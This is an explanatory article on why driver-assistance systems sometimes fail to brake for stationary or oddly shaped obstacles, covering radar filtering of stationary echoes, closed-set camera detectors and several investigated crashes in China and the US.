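# Why driver-assistance systems may not brake for obstacles they cannot classify

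## From sensor to brake: where an obstacle can be lost

A driver-assistance system steers a car, holds its speed and brakes for traffic ahead, while the driver must watch the road and take over when the system falls short. Its software estimates what lies ahead using signals from cameras, radar and, on some cars, lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. In China, 70.5% of new cars in 2026 have such a system, according to *智驾事故反复出现，暴露了什么？* (2026), an article from the business news outlet 第一财经 (Yicai). On most journeys these cars slow for traffic ahead without trouble, but they can also run into an overturned van, a concrete barrier or a hanging pole without slowing at all.

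The same article, of 27 November 2026, puts the number of publicly known Chinese cases since June 2025 at six or seven and names seven: a stationary obstacle in Suzhou, an overturned van on an expressway near Huzhou, a broken-down articulated lorry in the fast lane of the Jinan–Guangzhou expressway, an overturned vehicle in Fuzhou, a stationary repair vehicle struck at 108 km/h in Henan, a stationary works vehicle struck by a Hyptec car, and a suspended utility pole in Anji. The obstacles were stationary or slow, several lay on their side or had a shape unlike ordinary traffic, and most of the crashes happened at high speed. One carmaker's manual, which 第一财经 cites, warns that the system may fail to recognise similar obstacles: overturned, slanting or damaged vehicles, water-filled barriers, cones, fallen rocks and guardrails.

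This press tally cannot show how often the systems fail, because nobody knows how many similar obstacles they braked for. Its criteria are also loose. The Suzhou crash happened in March 2025, before the list's starting point, and killed a man on foot who was setting out a warning triangle behind his car. In the Huzhou case, the victim was a passer-by who had just freed the van's driver. The list is incomplete too. 郭 (2026), in *困了就开“智驾”？*, describes a crash on 23 August 2026 in which a car hit sand-filled crash barrels while its driver dozed. That car had first drifted out of its lane, however, so the steering had failed before braking came into question. 世界新聞網's *上海男開輔助駕駛上路 1件事分心…撞道路養護工1死1傷* describes an April 2025 crash in Shanghai in which a car on assistance hit a stopped road-maintenance vehicle and killed a worker while its driver was reaching for a bottle. Inattentive drivers recur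 throughout, probably because there is no crash to report when a driver looks up and brakes in time.

### Which function may brake, and when

Systems of this kind sit at Level 2 on the automation scale of SAE International, an engineering standards body. A Level 2 system, as NHTSA's *Summary Report* (2022) defines it, supplies both steering and speed control but requires the driver to stay fully engaged throughout. (NHTSA is the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road-safety regulator.)

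Separate functions run under that label and alongside it. Adaptive cruise control (ACC) holds a set speed and brakes moderately for traffic ahead. Forward collision warning (FCW) alerts the driver to a likely collision but leaves the braking to the driver. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) brakes hard by itself when a collision is imminent and the driver has not reacted enough. These functions share sensors, but each has its own conditions for acting, which manufacturers seldom disclose. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) made some of Ford's conditions public. It covers the board's investigation of two 2024 crashes in which Ford Mustang Mach-Es struck stopped cars at night.

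On that model, FCW has no minimum confidence level, and a radar detection alone can trigger it for a moving object. AEB brakes only when the combined camera and radar data reach level 5 on a confidence scale from 0 to 5. Above 65 mph (105 km/h), ACC does not slow for a stationary vehicle, which Ford defines as one that the sensors have never registered as moving. Ford told the investigators that it chose this rule because software can mistake signs, overpasses and bridge abutments for stopped cars, and because unnecessary sudden braking endangers the traffic behind.

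If a Mach-E approaches a stopped lorry at 110 km/h, ACC will not slow the car, however clearly the sensors register the lorry. This rules out early, moderate braking, which would do the least harm if it were a mistake, and leaves only AEB, which has the strictest condition for braking. A driver can also switch AEB off and still use hands-free assistance. Pedestrians are less protected than the lorry example suggests, because AEB and FCW on this car cover pedestrians and cyclists only up to 50 mph (80 km/h). These are one maker's limits on one model, and the cars in the Chinese cases may well have had different ones.

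第一财经 adds that most AEB systems can stop for a stationary target only from speeds up to about 80 to 100 km/h. Its claim that higher speeds are beyond the physical limit of braking seems too strong. For a car like the Mach-E on a dry, level road, the NTSB assumes a deceleration of 1 g and 0.2 seconds for the brakes to build up force. On those figures, a car at 106 km/h, the speed of the Huzhou crash, needs about 50 metres to stop, a distance it would cover in 1.7 seconds at that speed. The brakes can stop it in time if the command comes early enough, which depends on every step before the command.

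### The chain from sensing to braking

To brake for a van lying on its side in the lane 100 metres ahead, a driver-assistance system does the jobs described below. These are much the same across makers, though makers divide the processing differently and some train a single neural network to do several of the jobs at once.

First, the sensors collect data. The camera produces a stream of images, and the radar produces a list of reflections, each with a distance, a direction, a strength and a speed towards or away from the car. At this stage, none of the data has been grouped into objects such as a van.

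Detection software searches the data for parts that probably belong to one object and passes on candidates, such as a box around a patch of the image or a cluster of echoes at one position. Classification then gives each candidate a class learned in training, such as car or pedestrian, and a score for how well it fits. Many camera systems do both jobs in one step. A closed-set detector can report only the classes it was trained on and treats everything else as background. If the underside of a van resembles none of those classes, the detector may pass on no candidate, even with the van in the middle of the image.

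Sensor fusion combines the camera, radar and any lidar data into one estimate of what is ahead, and tracking links that estimate from one moment to the next. They pass on a list of objects, each with a position, speed, class and confidence level. The Mach-E's log, for example, records an object's distance ahead and to the side, whether it is moving or stationary, and the confidence level from 0 to 5.

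Prediction takes each tracked object and passes on where it will probably be over the next few seconds. For a stationary van the useful part of this reduces to a single number, the time to collision (TTC), which is the distance to the object divided by the closing speed:

TTC = d / v

At 106 km/h, or 29.4 metres per second, a van 100 metres away has a TTC of 3.4 seconds. The planning stage uses such numbers to choose a path and a speed, then outputs a target speed or deceleration. In plain ACC, planning involves little more than choosing the vehicle to follow and keeping a gap. The final step is the brake command, a request for a certain deceleration, which the system sends to the brake controller only if the relevant function's conditions are met.

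### Three failures that look alike

The crash looks the same to a witness or on dashboard video wherever in this chain the system loses the van, because the car holds its speed and hits it either way. But where the system lost the van matters a great deal to anyone trying to prevent the next crash.

An obstacle may never appear in the sensor data because another vehicle hides it until the last moment, the camera has too little light, or the obstacle is above the radar beam. No change to the software that processes the data will help in these cases. The car needs a better sensor, an additional one, or a lower speed.

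Alternatively, the sensors may have registered the van and the software discarded it. A radar filter can remove its echo along with those of signs and bridges, and a camera detector can treat it as background. Some software keeps it as an object of unknown class, meaning one it has detected but cannot classify with enough confidence. Whether the car brakes then depends on how the later stages handle such objects. 第一财经 attributes the Chinese crashes to filters that remove stationary radar returns and to training images that almost always show vehicles upright. Both mechanisms are real, but the article presents them as general engineering, not as findings from the cars that crashed.

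The last possibility is that the system recognised the van correctly but still did not brake, because a speed rule prevented ACC from responding or because confidence did not reach the AEB threshold in time. A maker can fix this by relaxing the rule or lowering the threshold, but this causes more phantom braking, where the system brakes for no reason.

### What crash records can settle

To tell these failures apart, an investigator would want the raw sensor data, the candidates, and the tracked objects with their confidence levels, over the whole approach. The Mach-E's main assistance module saves data from only the last two seconds before impact, with five readings and one small image per second. This record covers only the vehicle directly ahead, although the system tracks several. At 72 mph, the speed of one of the two Fords, a car travels about 64 metres in two seconds and needs about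 59 metres to stop, on the braking assumptions above. The record therefore begins at roughly the point where the car would have to start braking to avoid the crash. In the other Ford, the module saved nothing about the crash, and the NTSB could not establish why.

Even the surviving entries can be ambiguous, because the log can show no braking request whether the sensors missed an obstacle entirely or detected it too late or with too little confidence. Both cars recorded that AEB was switched on and had requested no braking. For the car with the missing data, the investigators took this to mean that the system had detected no hazard. But the other car's fused sensor data contained the stopped vehicle, at confidence zero, for the last 0.4 seconds.

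Crash data can also be hard to obtain. The investigators wrote that without Ford's help and a supplier's tool, neither they nor the police could have told whether hands-free assistance was on. US rules for event data recorders, the devices that save a car's speed and braking around a crash, do not require data about driver-assistance systems. A 2024 amendment lengthened the required recording from 5 to 20 seconds but did not add such data. Since July 2024, all new passenger cars in the European Union have had to record the state of their safety and accident-avoidance systems for the 30 seconds before a crash. Those records should show whether AEB acted, but not necessarily how the camera system interpreted the obstacle.

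Official investigations may also have a purpose other than locating a technical failure. Global Times' *Fatal expressway crash involving assisted-driving system sparks debate over driver responsibility* reports the findings of the investigation into the Jinan–Guangzhou crash. The lorry stalled in the left lane soon after 3:41 a.m. on 2 October 2025, and its driver put four cones behind it. The car's driver switched on driver assistance at 3:59:34 and took his hands off the wheel. At around 4 a.m. the car hit the lorry, killing all three people in the car. The reported findings assign responsibility to the two drivers and the haulage company, but do not place the failure at any stage between the car's sensors and its brakes.

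Data on many crashes might reveal what single records cannot, if the crashes were sorted by the object struck. 第一财经 cites a white paper by the China Automotive Technology and Research Center that found crashes caused by over-reliance on driver assistance rose more than 200% from 2022 to 2025, but that figure counts crashes by cause, not by the object struck.

The US regulator NHTSA has required makers since 2021 to report serious crashes, such as those in which someone died or an airbag deployed, if a Level 2 system was in use within the 30 seconds before the crash. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) calls this the only national crash-reporting requirement for vehicles with driving automation. In a 2026 notice, *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems (ADS)*, NHTSA sought approval to collect the reports for three more years.

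Most of the reports come from Tesla, which had filed 2,439 by December 2025, about 85% of the total. No other maker had filed more than 99. Tesla learns of most of its crashes from data that its cars transmit. Ford learned of one of the two Mach-E crashes from a post on an owners' forum and of the other from the investigators, a month after it happened. The NTSB concluded that the database probably understates the number of crashes. NHTSA cautions in its *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* that entries may be incomplete or unverified. It also warns, on its online charts of crashes involving more highly automated vehicles, that one crash can appear more than once and that a vehicle may have hit several objects.

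The first release of this data, in 2022, included an official count of collisions by object struck. Automotive Fleet reports 116 collisions with another vehicle, 78 with a fixed object other than a pole, 20 with a pole, and 4 with a cyclist or pedestrian. These categories are too broad for the question here, because a van on its side, a lorry stalled in the fast lane and a car slowing in a queue would all count as "another vehicle".

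## Why radar returns from stationary objects are discarded

A van lying on its side often returns a strong radar echo because it has a lot of bare metal facing the road. Bridges, signs, guardrails and parked cars also return strong echoes, and a car passes hundreds of them for every van on its side in its lane. The engineers who built the first adaptive cruise control systems could not separate the two groups, so they discarded the echoes from both.

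### What the radar measures

A car's radar transmits radio waves, mostly between 76 and 81 GHz, and picks up the reflections. It sends them as chirps, short signals whose frequency rises steadily. By the time an echo returns, the outgoing signal has moved on to a higher frequency, and the gap between the two gives the distance. The wider the band of frequencies B that a chirp sweeps, the closer together two objects can be and still appear separate (c is the speed of light):

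ΔR = c / 2B

The radar calculates closing speed from the Doppler shift, the change in an object's echo caused by its motion towards or away from the radar. It measures this shift across a rapid series of chirps.

For the angle, the radar compares the signals at several antennas in a row, because an echo from one side reaches the nearest antenna slightly before the next. The smallest angle it can resolve depends on the wavelength λ, about 3.9 mm at these frequencies, and the width D of the row:

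θ ≈ λ / D

A row of antennas that fits behind a car's badge is only a few centimetres wide, so the radar is poor at telling apart objects in similar directions. *A Novel Approach to Vehicle Pose Estimation using Automotive Radar* (2021) gives figures for a commercial 79 GHz chip with three transmit and four receive antennas. The chip could separate objects whose distances differed by 0.17 metres or whose speeds differed by 0.04 metres per second, but it could separate them by direction only if they were at least 8 degrees apart. At the chip's maximum range of 94 metres, 8 degrees spans about 13 metres.

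### Why a stopped lorry resembles a bridge

Doppler gives only the speed along the line between the radar and the object. If the object is standing still, all of that speed comes from the car's own motion. *RadarTrack* (2025) uses this relation to sort stationary from moving objects, where v is the car's speed and θ the angle between its direction of travel and the object:

closing speed = v × cos θ

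A car travelling at 106 km/h, as in the Huzhou crash, closes on a stopped lorry straight ahead and a manhole cover in the same lane at the same speed, 29.4 metres per second. A sign 150 metres away and 5 metres above the radar is at an angle of 1.9 degrees, which lowers its closing speed by less than 0.02 metres per second. *SAFERad* (2025) puts the speed resolution of most automotive radars at around 0.25 metres per second. At that resolution, the radar could not distinguish the sign's speed from the lorry's until the car was about 40 metres from the sign, too close to stop.

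An echo's direction does not reliably show whether the object is in the car's path either. A radar with a 4-degree beam, twice as sharp as the chip described above, covers a strip about 10 metres wide at 150 metres. That is nearly three motorway lanes, so an echo could come from the car's own lane, the next one or the hard shoulder. Height is even harder to determine, because conventional radars have their antennas in a horizontal row and, as *RadarXFormer* (2026) explains, cannot resolve elevation, the vertical angle. Even if the beam were also 4 degrees from top to bottom, a sign 1.9 degrees up would fall in the same beam as a lorry beneath it.

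In a post reproduced in CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autopilot Upgrade Will Make Radar A Primary Control Sensor* (2016), Tesla wrote that a sign on a rise, or a bridge where the road dips underneath, often appears to be on a collision course with the car, and that by the time the slope changes it is too late to brake. Small objects can also return a strong echo. According to Fortune (2016), Tesla warned that the bottom of a soda can on the road can resemble a large, dangerous object on radar.

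### The filter and the exception for cars that stop

Adaptive cruise control (ACC) reached expensive cars in the late 1990s, and most systems used radar. Ars Technica's *Why emergency braking systems sometimes hit parked cars and lane dividers* (2018) describes the designers' reasoning. The systems were meant for motorways, where nearly every stationary object is beside or above the road. Ignoring stationary objects was therefore almost always correct, and the designers expected the driver to deal with the rare obstacle in the lane. Sam Abuelsamid, an industry analyst and former automotive engineer, told Ars Technica that programming cars to ignore stationary objects at higher speeds was "pretty much universal".

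For each echo, the software calculates the closing speed that a stationary object at that angle would have and compares it with the measured speed. *A Novel Approach to Vehicle Pose Estimation using Automotive Radar* counts an echo as stationary if the two differ by less than 0.5 metres per second. That study kept the stationary echoes and discarded the rest, whereas an ACC filter does the reverse. A car travelling at 106 km/h closes on a car ahead doing 80 km/h at 7.2 metres per second, far below the 29.4 expected for a stationary object, so the filter keeps the echo. The overturned van's echo matches the expected speed, so the filter discards it along with the echoes from signs.

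Makers have to widen the band of speeds treated as stationary to allow for errors in measuring the car's own speed. *RaMOD* (2026), which describes a method for detecting moving objects in raw radar data, notes that suppressing this band also removes some road users who are moving much more slowly than the car behind them. A lorry crawling along with a fault could be one of them.

The filter usually keeps a car that brakes to a halt in view because the software was already tracking it. *Systematic Categorization of Influencing Factors on Radar-Based Perception* (Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) describes how tracking software predicts where each known object will be next and assigns new detections to that prediction. While the car is moving, its speed distinguishes it from the background, and the software starts a track. Once it stops, its echo has the same closing speed as a signpost's, but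 the track already predicts an echo at that position, so the software can continue following it. A lorry that broke down ten minutes earlier was never moving in the radar's view, so its echo has no existing track to join.

The rule causes a problem when the car in front changes lanes to avoid an obstacle, which engineers call a cut-out. ACC loses the car it was following, and the obstacle may never have moved within the radar's range. Volvo's *Switching target vehicles with Adaptive Cruise Control*, a page from its owner's manual, warns that above about 30 km/h the system will ignore a stationary vehicle and accelerate to the stored speed, so the driver must brake. Polestar's *Change of target with cruise control functions* gives the same 30 km/h limit. Ford's rule for ACC applies only at motorway speeds, although NHTSA puts the limit at 62 mph, slightly below the NTSB's figure.

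Makers' concern about braking for signs and bridges has some support. Scholtes and Eckstein cite a driving campaign by comma.ai, a maker of driver-assistance equipment, in which overhead structures triggered two of the ten automatic emergency braking activations where the driver had not intervened. Ten activations are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that systems sometimes mistake overhead structures for obstacles on real roads. Phil Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told Carrier Management (2019) that a car that braked for every object it sensed ahead would produce endless false alarms.

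In 2016, Tesla planned to learn which radar echoes were harmless. Its cars would record the positions of stationary radar objects and compare when the software would have braked with what the driver did. Tesla would whitelist an object if several cars drove safely past it. Tesla said the cars would not brake on radar evidence until the data showed that false braking would be rare. The method suits bridges and signs because they don't move, but it depends on other Teslas having passed the same spot.

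### Culver City, January 2018

At about 8:40 a.m. on 22 January 2018, a 2014 Tesla Model S using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, was travelling south in the carpool lane of Interstate 405 in Culver City, California. A fire engine attending an earlier collision on the other side of the highway stood diagonally across the lane with its emergency lights on. NTSB's *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2019) reconstructs the car's approach from data that Tesla downloaded from it.

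Fifteen seconds before the crash, the Tesla was moving at 9 mph in heavy traffic behind another vehicle. From seven to four seconds before impact, it held a steady 21 mph (34 km/h) behind a different vehicle, which the driver remembered as a large SUV or a pickup. The gap shrank from 148 to 108 feet (45 to 33 metres) as that vehicle slowed. Three to four seconds before impact, the vehicle ahead moved to the right around the fire engine.

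Adaptive cruise control no longer had a vehicle to follow, so the car began to accelerate towards 80 mph, the speed the driver had set about five minutes earlier. The system detected a stationary object in the car's path 0.49 seconds before impact, and the forward collision warning sounded. Automatic emergency braking did not activate, and the driver neither braked nor steered. The Tesla hit the empty fire engine at 30.9 mph (50 km/h). The driver reported no injuries.

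The Tesla had ample room to stop when the lead vehicle left the lane. Under the assumptions the NTSB later used for the Mach-E, a car at 21 mph stops in under 7 metres. The Tesla travelled about 35 metres in the last three seconds before impact. When the warning came, it had less than 7 metres left and needed about 11 to stop. Full braking from then on would have reduced the impact speed to a little over 20 mph.

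This looks very much like the effect of the stationary filter, and the car's behaviour matches the warning in Volvo's manual almost exactly. But the investigators had no camera data, and their report does not include the radar's unfiltered echoes. The lead vehicle may also have hidden the fire engine before changing lanes, although Scholtes and Eckstein note that radar can sometimes detect a hidden vehicle through reflections that pass under the one in front. AEB on this car needed the radar and camera to agree, and Tesla told the investigators that unusual vehicle shapes could delay or prevent the system from classifying a vehicle as a threat. A fire engine parked at an angle may have had such a shape, so the camera could have delayed or prevented braking even if the radar had kept the echo.

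The NTSB's probable cause included the driver's inattention and overreliance on the system, and an Autopilot design that let him disengage from driving. The car had detected no hands on the wheel for the last 3 minutes and 41 seconds. But his driving does not explain why the car accelerated. David Zuby of the IIHS told Carrier Management that his institute had seen this kind of problem in other makers' systems too. The NTSB reports that both Mach-E crashes of 2024 also followed a cut-out, in which a car ahead of the Ford in the same lane swerved around the stopped vehicle moments before the Ford hit it.

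### What imaging radar changes

Driver-assistance systems filter out stationary radar echoes because conventional radar cannot locate them accurately enough. Imaging radar, also called 4D radar, has antennas spread vertically as well as horizontally, so it measures elevation along with distance, horizontal angle and speed. If it can locate an echo at bumper height in the middle of the lane, there is much less reason to discard that echo for being stationary.

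One earlier way to estimate an object's height uses the part of the radar signal that reflects off the road. This part strengthens or weakens the direct echo depending on the distance, so as the car approaches, the echo of a high object fluctuates faster than that of a low one. *FMCW Radar Height Estimation of Moving Vehicles by Analyzing Multipath Reflections* (2023) cites earlier work that used this effect to tell bridges from stationary vehicles. But the pattern emerges only over a stretch of road, which leaves the car less distance in which to stop, whereas a vertical array can measure the angle immediately.

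How well it does so still depends on its size. By the formula above, an array must be about 12 centimetres tall to separate a lorry from a sign 1.9 degrees above it. Designers can get finer resolution from a small sensor by pairing every transmit antenna with every receive antenna, so that each pair acts as one virtual antenna. The chip with 8-degree resolution has 12 such pairs. The radars in *Stereo 4D Radar for 3D Object Detection* (2026), with 12 transmit and 16 receive antennas, have 192.

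Sharp horizontal resolution does not let a radar separate objects by height. *3D Point Splatting for mmWave Radar Novel View Synthesis* (2026) used a virtual row of antennas about 16 centimetres wide and resolved about 6 centimetres in distance and 1.4 degrees horizontally. At 150 metres, 1.4 degrees spans about 3.7 metres, or one lane. Because the antennas form a single row, echoes from every height at the same distance and horizontal angle still land in one cell.

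Software can also discard the height information that a radar measures. *Weather-Robust Scene Semantics with Vision-Aligned 4D Radar* (2026) uses K-Radar, a public dataset whose radar divides 30 degrees of elevation into 37 steps of about 0.8 degrees each. The paper calls this vertical resolution coarse and keeps only the strongest signal across all 37 steps, a reduction it describes as standard. This is sensible for many purposes because traffic occupies a narrow band of heights, but it puts the overhead sign and the lorry below back into the same cell.

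A cheaper approach is to train a neural network to fill in detail that a small radar cannot resolve. *Towards Foundational Models for Single-Chip Radar* (2025) reports recovering fine horizontal and vertical detail from single frames, given a large enough training set. This could bring height estimates to ordinary cars, but some of the detail then comes from patterns in the training data. The review *4D Radar Perception Algorithms for Autonomous Driving* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) warns that such methods may infer structure that the measured echoes do not directly support. That risk is probably greatest for shapes that are rare in the training data, such as a van on its side.

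### Weak echoes and false ones

Even a radar with excellent angular resolution needs an echo to detect an object. Echo strength falls with the fourth power of distance, so an object's echo is a sixteenth as strong at 150 metres as at 75 metres. Echo strength also depends on the object's material, shape and orientation. Plastic lets most of the signal through, so carmakers can mount a radar behind a plastic bumper, and an empty plastic barrier is probably a poor reflector.

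Radars often discard weak echoes before any filter for stationary objects runs. Most first apply a threshold that adapts to the surrounding noise to keep the false-alarm rate constant. Wu and colleagues point out that this removes everything below the threshold before a neural network receives the data. Lowering the threshold would keep more faint obstacles, but also more clutter (unwanted echoes from the surroundings).

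Other echoes are strong but misleading. In multipath, a signal bounces off a guardrail or another vehicle on its way back, so the radar detects an object where there is none. *Fast Rule-Based Clutter Detection in Automotive Radar Data* (2021) gives rules for finding echoes that have bounced repeatedly between the radar's own car and another object. Stationary objects cause the same kind of clutter, but the rules apply only to moving detections because extending them risked mislabelling genuine echoes. A system that stops filtering out stationary echoes would therefore need another way to remove the false ones.

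Research data on this problem are also limited. *Stereo 4D Radar for 3D Object Detection* labelled 66,000 objects, all saloon cars, partly to keep differences in reflectivity from complicating the results. The dataset behind *Redefining Radar Segmentation* (2025) did not label stationary objects individually, so the researchers had to identify their echoes from the car's recorded motion. Good results on such data are encouraging for ordinary traffic, but they are weak evidence that an imaging radar would pick out an overturned van or a hanging pole in time to brake.

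## Why a camera trained on a fixed list of objects misses others

Neighbouring pixels in a driving camera's image are usually less than a tenth of a degree apart, whereas the small radar chip described above can separate two objects only if they are 8 degrees apart. A camera can therefore show that a sign hangs above a lorry, and which lane the lorry is in. This is probably one reason why some makers require the camera to confirm a radar echo before the car brakes hard, as Tesla did on the car that crashed in Culver City. But software still has to work out which pixels belong to an object that matters. It usually does this with a closed-set detector, a neural network, and the obstacles the detector misses depend largely on its training.

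### From labelled boxes to detections

Training starts with images in which people have drawn a box around each object of interest and named its class. *Towards Open World Object Detection* (Joseph, Khan and colleagues, 2021) describes each label as five values: the class, the two coordinates of the box's centre, and the box's width and height. The training program compares the network's output with these labels, adjusts the network to reduce the error, and repeats this for many images.

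Two standard research datasets, Pascal VOC and MS-COCO, have only 20 and 80 object classes. COCO includes people, bicycles and some animals as well as motor vehicles, but *Data collection from highways* (2026) points out that it has no classes for debris, lost loads or construction machinery. Carmakers seldom publish their own class lists.

On the road, a typical detector examines thousands of regions of each image, at different positions and sizes, and calculates a score for every class in every region. Many detectors turn these scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax, where s is a score, k is the class in question and the sum runs over all classes:

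p(k) = exp(s_k) / Σ exp(s_j)

One of the classes is "background", which stands for everything not on the list. Suppose that a region of the image contains an overturned truck, and that the network produces these scores:

| Class | Score s | exp(s) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 1.2 | 3.32 | 0.16 |
| Truck | 1.5 | 4.48 | 0.22 |
| Pedestrian | 0.3 | 1.35 | 0.07 |
| Background | 2.4 | 11.02 | 0.55 |

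Background has the highest probability, so the detector reports nothing. Yet the probabilities of the other three classes add up to 0.45, a fair amount of evidence that something is there. The detector loses that evidence because it evaluates each class separately, and the later stages receive no box.

Many other detectors score each class separately and have no background class. They convert each score s to a probability p = 1 / (1 + exp(−s)), and the probabilities need not add up to one. A score of −2 for truck gives a probability of 0.12, and if every other class scores equally low, these detectors also miss the truck.

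The detector next discards every candidate below a confidence threshold, such as 0.5. A threshold of 0.2 could keep the truck in the table if the software ignored the background score, but it would also let through many shadows and reflections. Finally, the software removes duplicates, because one vehicle usually produces several overlapping boxes. It keeps the box with the highest score and deletes any other that overlaps it too much. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. Some newer detectors learn to output one box per object and skip this step.

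A detector that misses a truck in one image may keep missing it, even though the camera takes many images a second. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) assumes, without measuring it, that a detector will probably make the same error on very similar images. If so, a long run of misses is more likely than it would be if the errors were independent. At 106 km/h and 30 images a second, the car moves about one metre between images, so a truck 100 metres away looks almost the same from one image to the next.

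### How training suppresses unlabelled objects

During training, "background" covers every region that nobody labelled, not just road, sky and trees. If a training image shows a heap of rubble on the hard shoulder and the list has no class for rubble, the training program treats "background" as the correct answer there.

Training programs commonly measure the error as −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gave to the correct answer. If someone has labelled the region in the table as a truck, the error is 1.50, and training raises the truck score. If nobody has labelled it, the error is 0.60, and training raises the background score and lowers the other three. Those three fall in proportion to their probabilities, so training most reduces the score for "truck", the class under which the network came closest to reporting the object. After many such images, the network learns to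 give low scores to solid objects that nobody labelled.

*Learning to Detect Every Thing in an Open World* (2021) tested a way to avoid this. The researchers pasted labelled objects onto plain backgrounds, each enlarged from a small patch of the same image, which left few unlabelled objects for the detector to learn to ignore. They trained the detector on these images together with real ones, and it then found many objects that COCO has no label for. The list of classes had not changed, so this is good evidence that ordinary training had caused many of the earlier misses.

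Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026), some of whom work at Aptiv, a supplier to carmakers, measured this more directly for roads in *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*. They trained a detector on the ordinary classes of a street-scene dataset, then tested it on three sets of images containing unfamiliar objects. They counted any box around the object as a success, whatever class the detector gave it. The detector still found only 142 of 557 objects (25.5%) in one set and 553 of 1,928 (28.7%) in another. It found 60.9% in the third, but produced 6,772 false detections along with 445 correct ones.

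These results come from a research detector, not a production car, and at least one of the two low-scoring sets consists of small objects scattered on the road. A van on its side is much larger and would probably be easier to find. In the same paper, detectors trained to flag unfamiliar objects as unknown raised the first of those figures to 85.2%.

### Confident mistakes

An unfamiliar object can also receive a high probability for the wrong class. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so adding the same amount to all of them leaves every probability unchanged. Suppose a pile of rocks scores 5 for truck, 1 for car, 0 for pedestrian and 1 for background. The probability for truck is then 0.96 because truck scored far above the alternatives, whether or not the network has ever processed anything like a rock pile. Training controls the scores for images that resemble the training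 data, but for other images a score may be high or low more or less by accident.

An earlier study by Dhamija and others, cited by Joseph and colleagues, found that leading detectors often put unknown objects into a known class with very high probability, even when the detectors had trained with a background class or scored each class separately. *Beyond Proposals* (2026) presents a newer detector meant to recognise unknown objects as unknown, but in some cases it still suppressed the correct "unknown" response and kept a wrong familiar label.

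A wrong label can be harmless, for example if the car mistakes a rock pile for a truck and brakes for it. But it can also make the software apply the wrong rule. If software with the Mach-E's speed limit on braking for pedestrians mistook a traffic barrel on a motorway for a person, AEB might not brake. A wrong label can also cause an error in the distance estimate, because the software may assume the wrong size for the object.

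### Familiar objects in unfamiliar poses

A rock pile is usually not on the list, and a maker can deal with that by adding a class. A van on its roof belongs to a class already on the list, but the network may have been trained on few or no images of vans in that position. For this problem, the maker needs images of vans upside down, on their sides and across the lane.

Images of overturned vehicles are hard to collect in ordinary traffic. *Safety-Critical Learning for Long-Tail Events* (2025) describes 128 days of roadside camera recordings on a motorway. Software identified 831,969 vehicles and 120 breakdowns, about one for every 6,900 vehicles, and most vehicles that break down presumably stay upright. Makers can collect far more images from their fleets, or generate artificial ones, but few disclose how many overturned vehicles their training data contain. An article in 第一财经 argues that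 an overturned vehicle looks more like a wall than a vehicle to the software. This is plausible, but the article doesn't test it.

Laboratory tests show that an object's pose affects whether a classifier recognises it. *Strike (with) a Pose* (2018) tested image classifiers on computer models of familiar objects in different positions and rotations. Google's Inception-v3, a well-known classifier, recognised a school bus from the front but failed when the bus was flipped over. Across all possible positions and rotations, classifiers of this kind labelled only 3.09% correctly. Many of those poses never occur on a road, so the percentage is a poor guide to how often a car's camera fails. The result for YOLOv3 is more relevant because this detector draws boxes around objects, as a driving system does. It also failed on 75.5% of the images chosen because Inception-v3 had failed on them.

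Later networks were better but still lost accuracy on objects in unusual poses. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022) tested 38 of them and found drops between 14.5% and 45.5%. The average drop was only 5.2% on real photographs of objects from various angles, so moderate changes of viewpoint seem to reduce accuracy much less than turning an object upside down. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024), people clearly outperformed every network except Google's Gemini, a large general-purpose model. Gemini's result suggests that the weakness is not permanent, but such a model may be too slow for a car that has to process many images a second. People also became much less reliable when the researchers limited their viewing time.

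*Abductive Ego-View Accident Video Understanding for Safe Driving Perception* (2024) ran four detectors on dashboard video of crashes, whereas the three studies above used no driving footage. In the frames the paper shows, all four detectors missed a cyclist and a pedestrian in a distorted posture. The paper also lists cars and buses that detectors labelled as trucks. Missing a cyclist or pedestrian would matter far more for braking than mistaking a car for a truck. The frames are selected examples, so they give no failure rate.

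### Williston and Delray Beach

Drivers often see the side of a lorry trailer, but in 2016 makers had not designed AEB to brake for it. On the afternoon of 7 May that year, a 2015 Tesla Model S on Autopilot was travelling at 74 mph (119 km/h) on a highway west of Williston, Florida, when an oncoming lorry turned left across its path. The car went under the trailer, which sheared off its roof, and the driver died.

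According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), the two drivers could have had up to 10.4 seconds to notice each other. The car's data contained no sign that it had detected the lorry, either as a moving hazard or a stationary object. The car gave no warning and did not brake.

The camera's processing chip, the EyeQ3, came from the Israeli supplier Mobileye. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2017), which closed the regulator's defect investigation, explains that the chip classified vehicles using a large dataset of images of their rears. The side of a trailer would not have been a "true" target in that dataset. In a statement that appears in Electrek's *Tesla elaborates on Autopilot’s automatic emergency braking capacity over Mobileye’s system*, Mobileye likewise said that the AEB of the time was designed specifically to avoid rear-end collisions.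 It promised detection of vehicles turning across the car's path from 2018, and said that Euro NCAP, the European safety-rating programme, would include this in its ratings from 2020.

Other makers' systems had the same limit. NHTSA surveyed a dozen makers, and none reported that any of its AEB systems up to the 2016 model year was designed to brake for crossing vehicles. On a test track, neither a Model S nor a Mercedes C300 responded effectively to a realistic dummy vehicle crossing ahead. NHTSA found no defect because the system had worked as its designers intended.

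Tesla gave a different account from Mobileye's. In its reply, which Electrek also printed, Tesla said that since January 2016 Autopilot had braked for anything that interrupted the road surface ahead, if the radar signal was consistent. It blamed the failure to brake on the trailer's high white side and a radar echo much like that of an overhead sign. The NTSB's report supports part of Tesla's account. According to the report, with adaptive cruise control on, the car could brake for an object that the camera had detected but could not classify, if the radar detected it too. The list of classes alone therefore cannot explain why the car did not brake.

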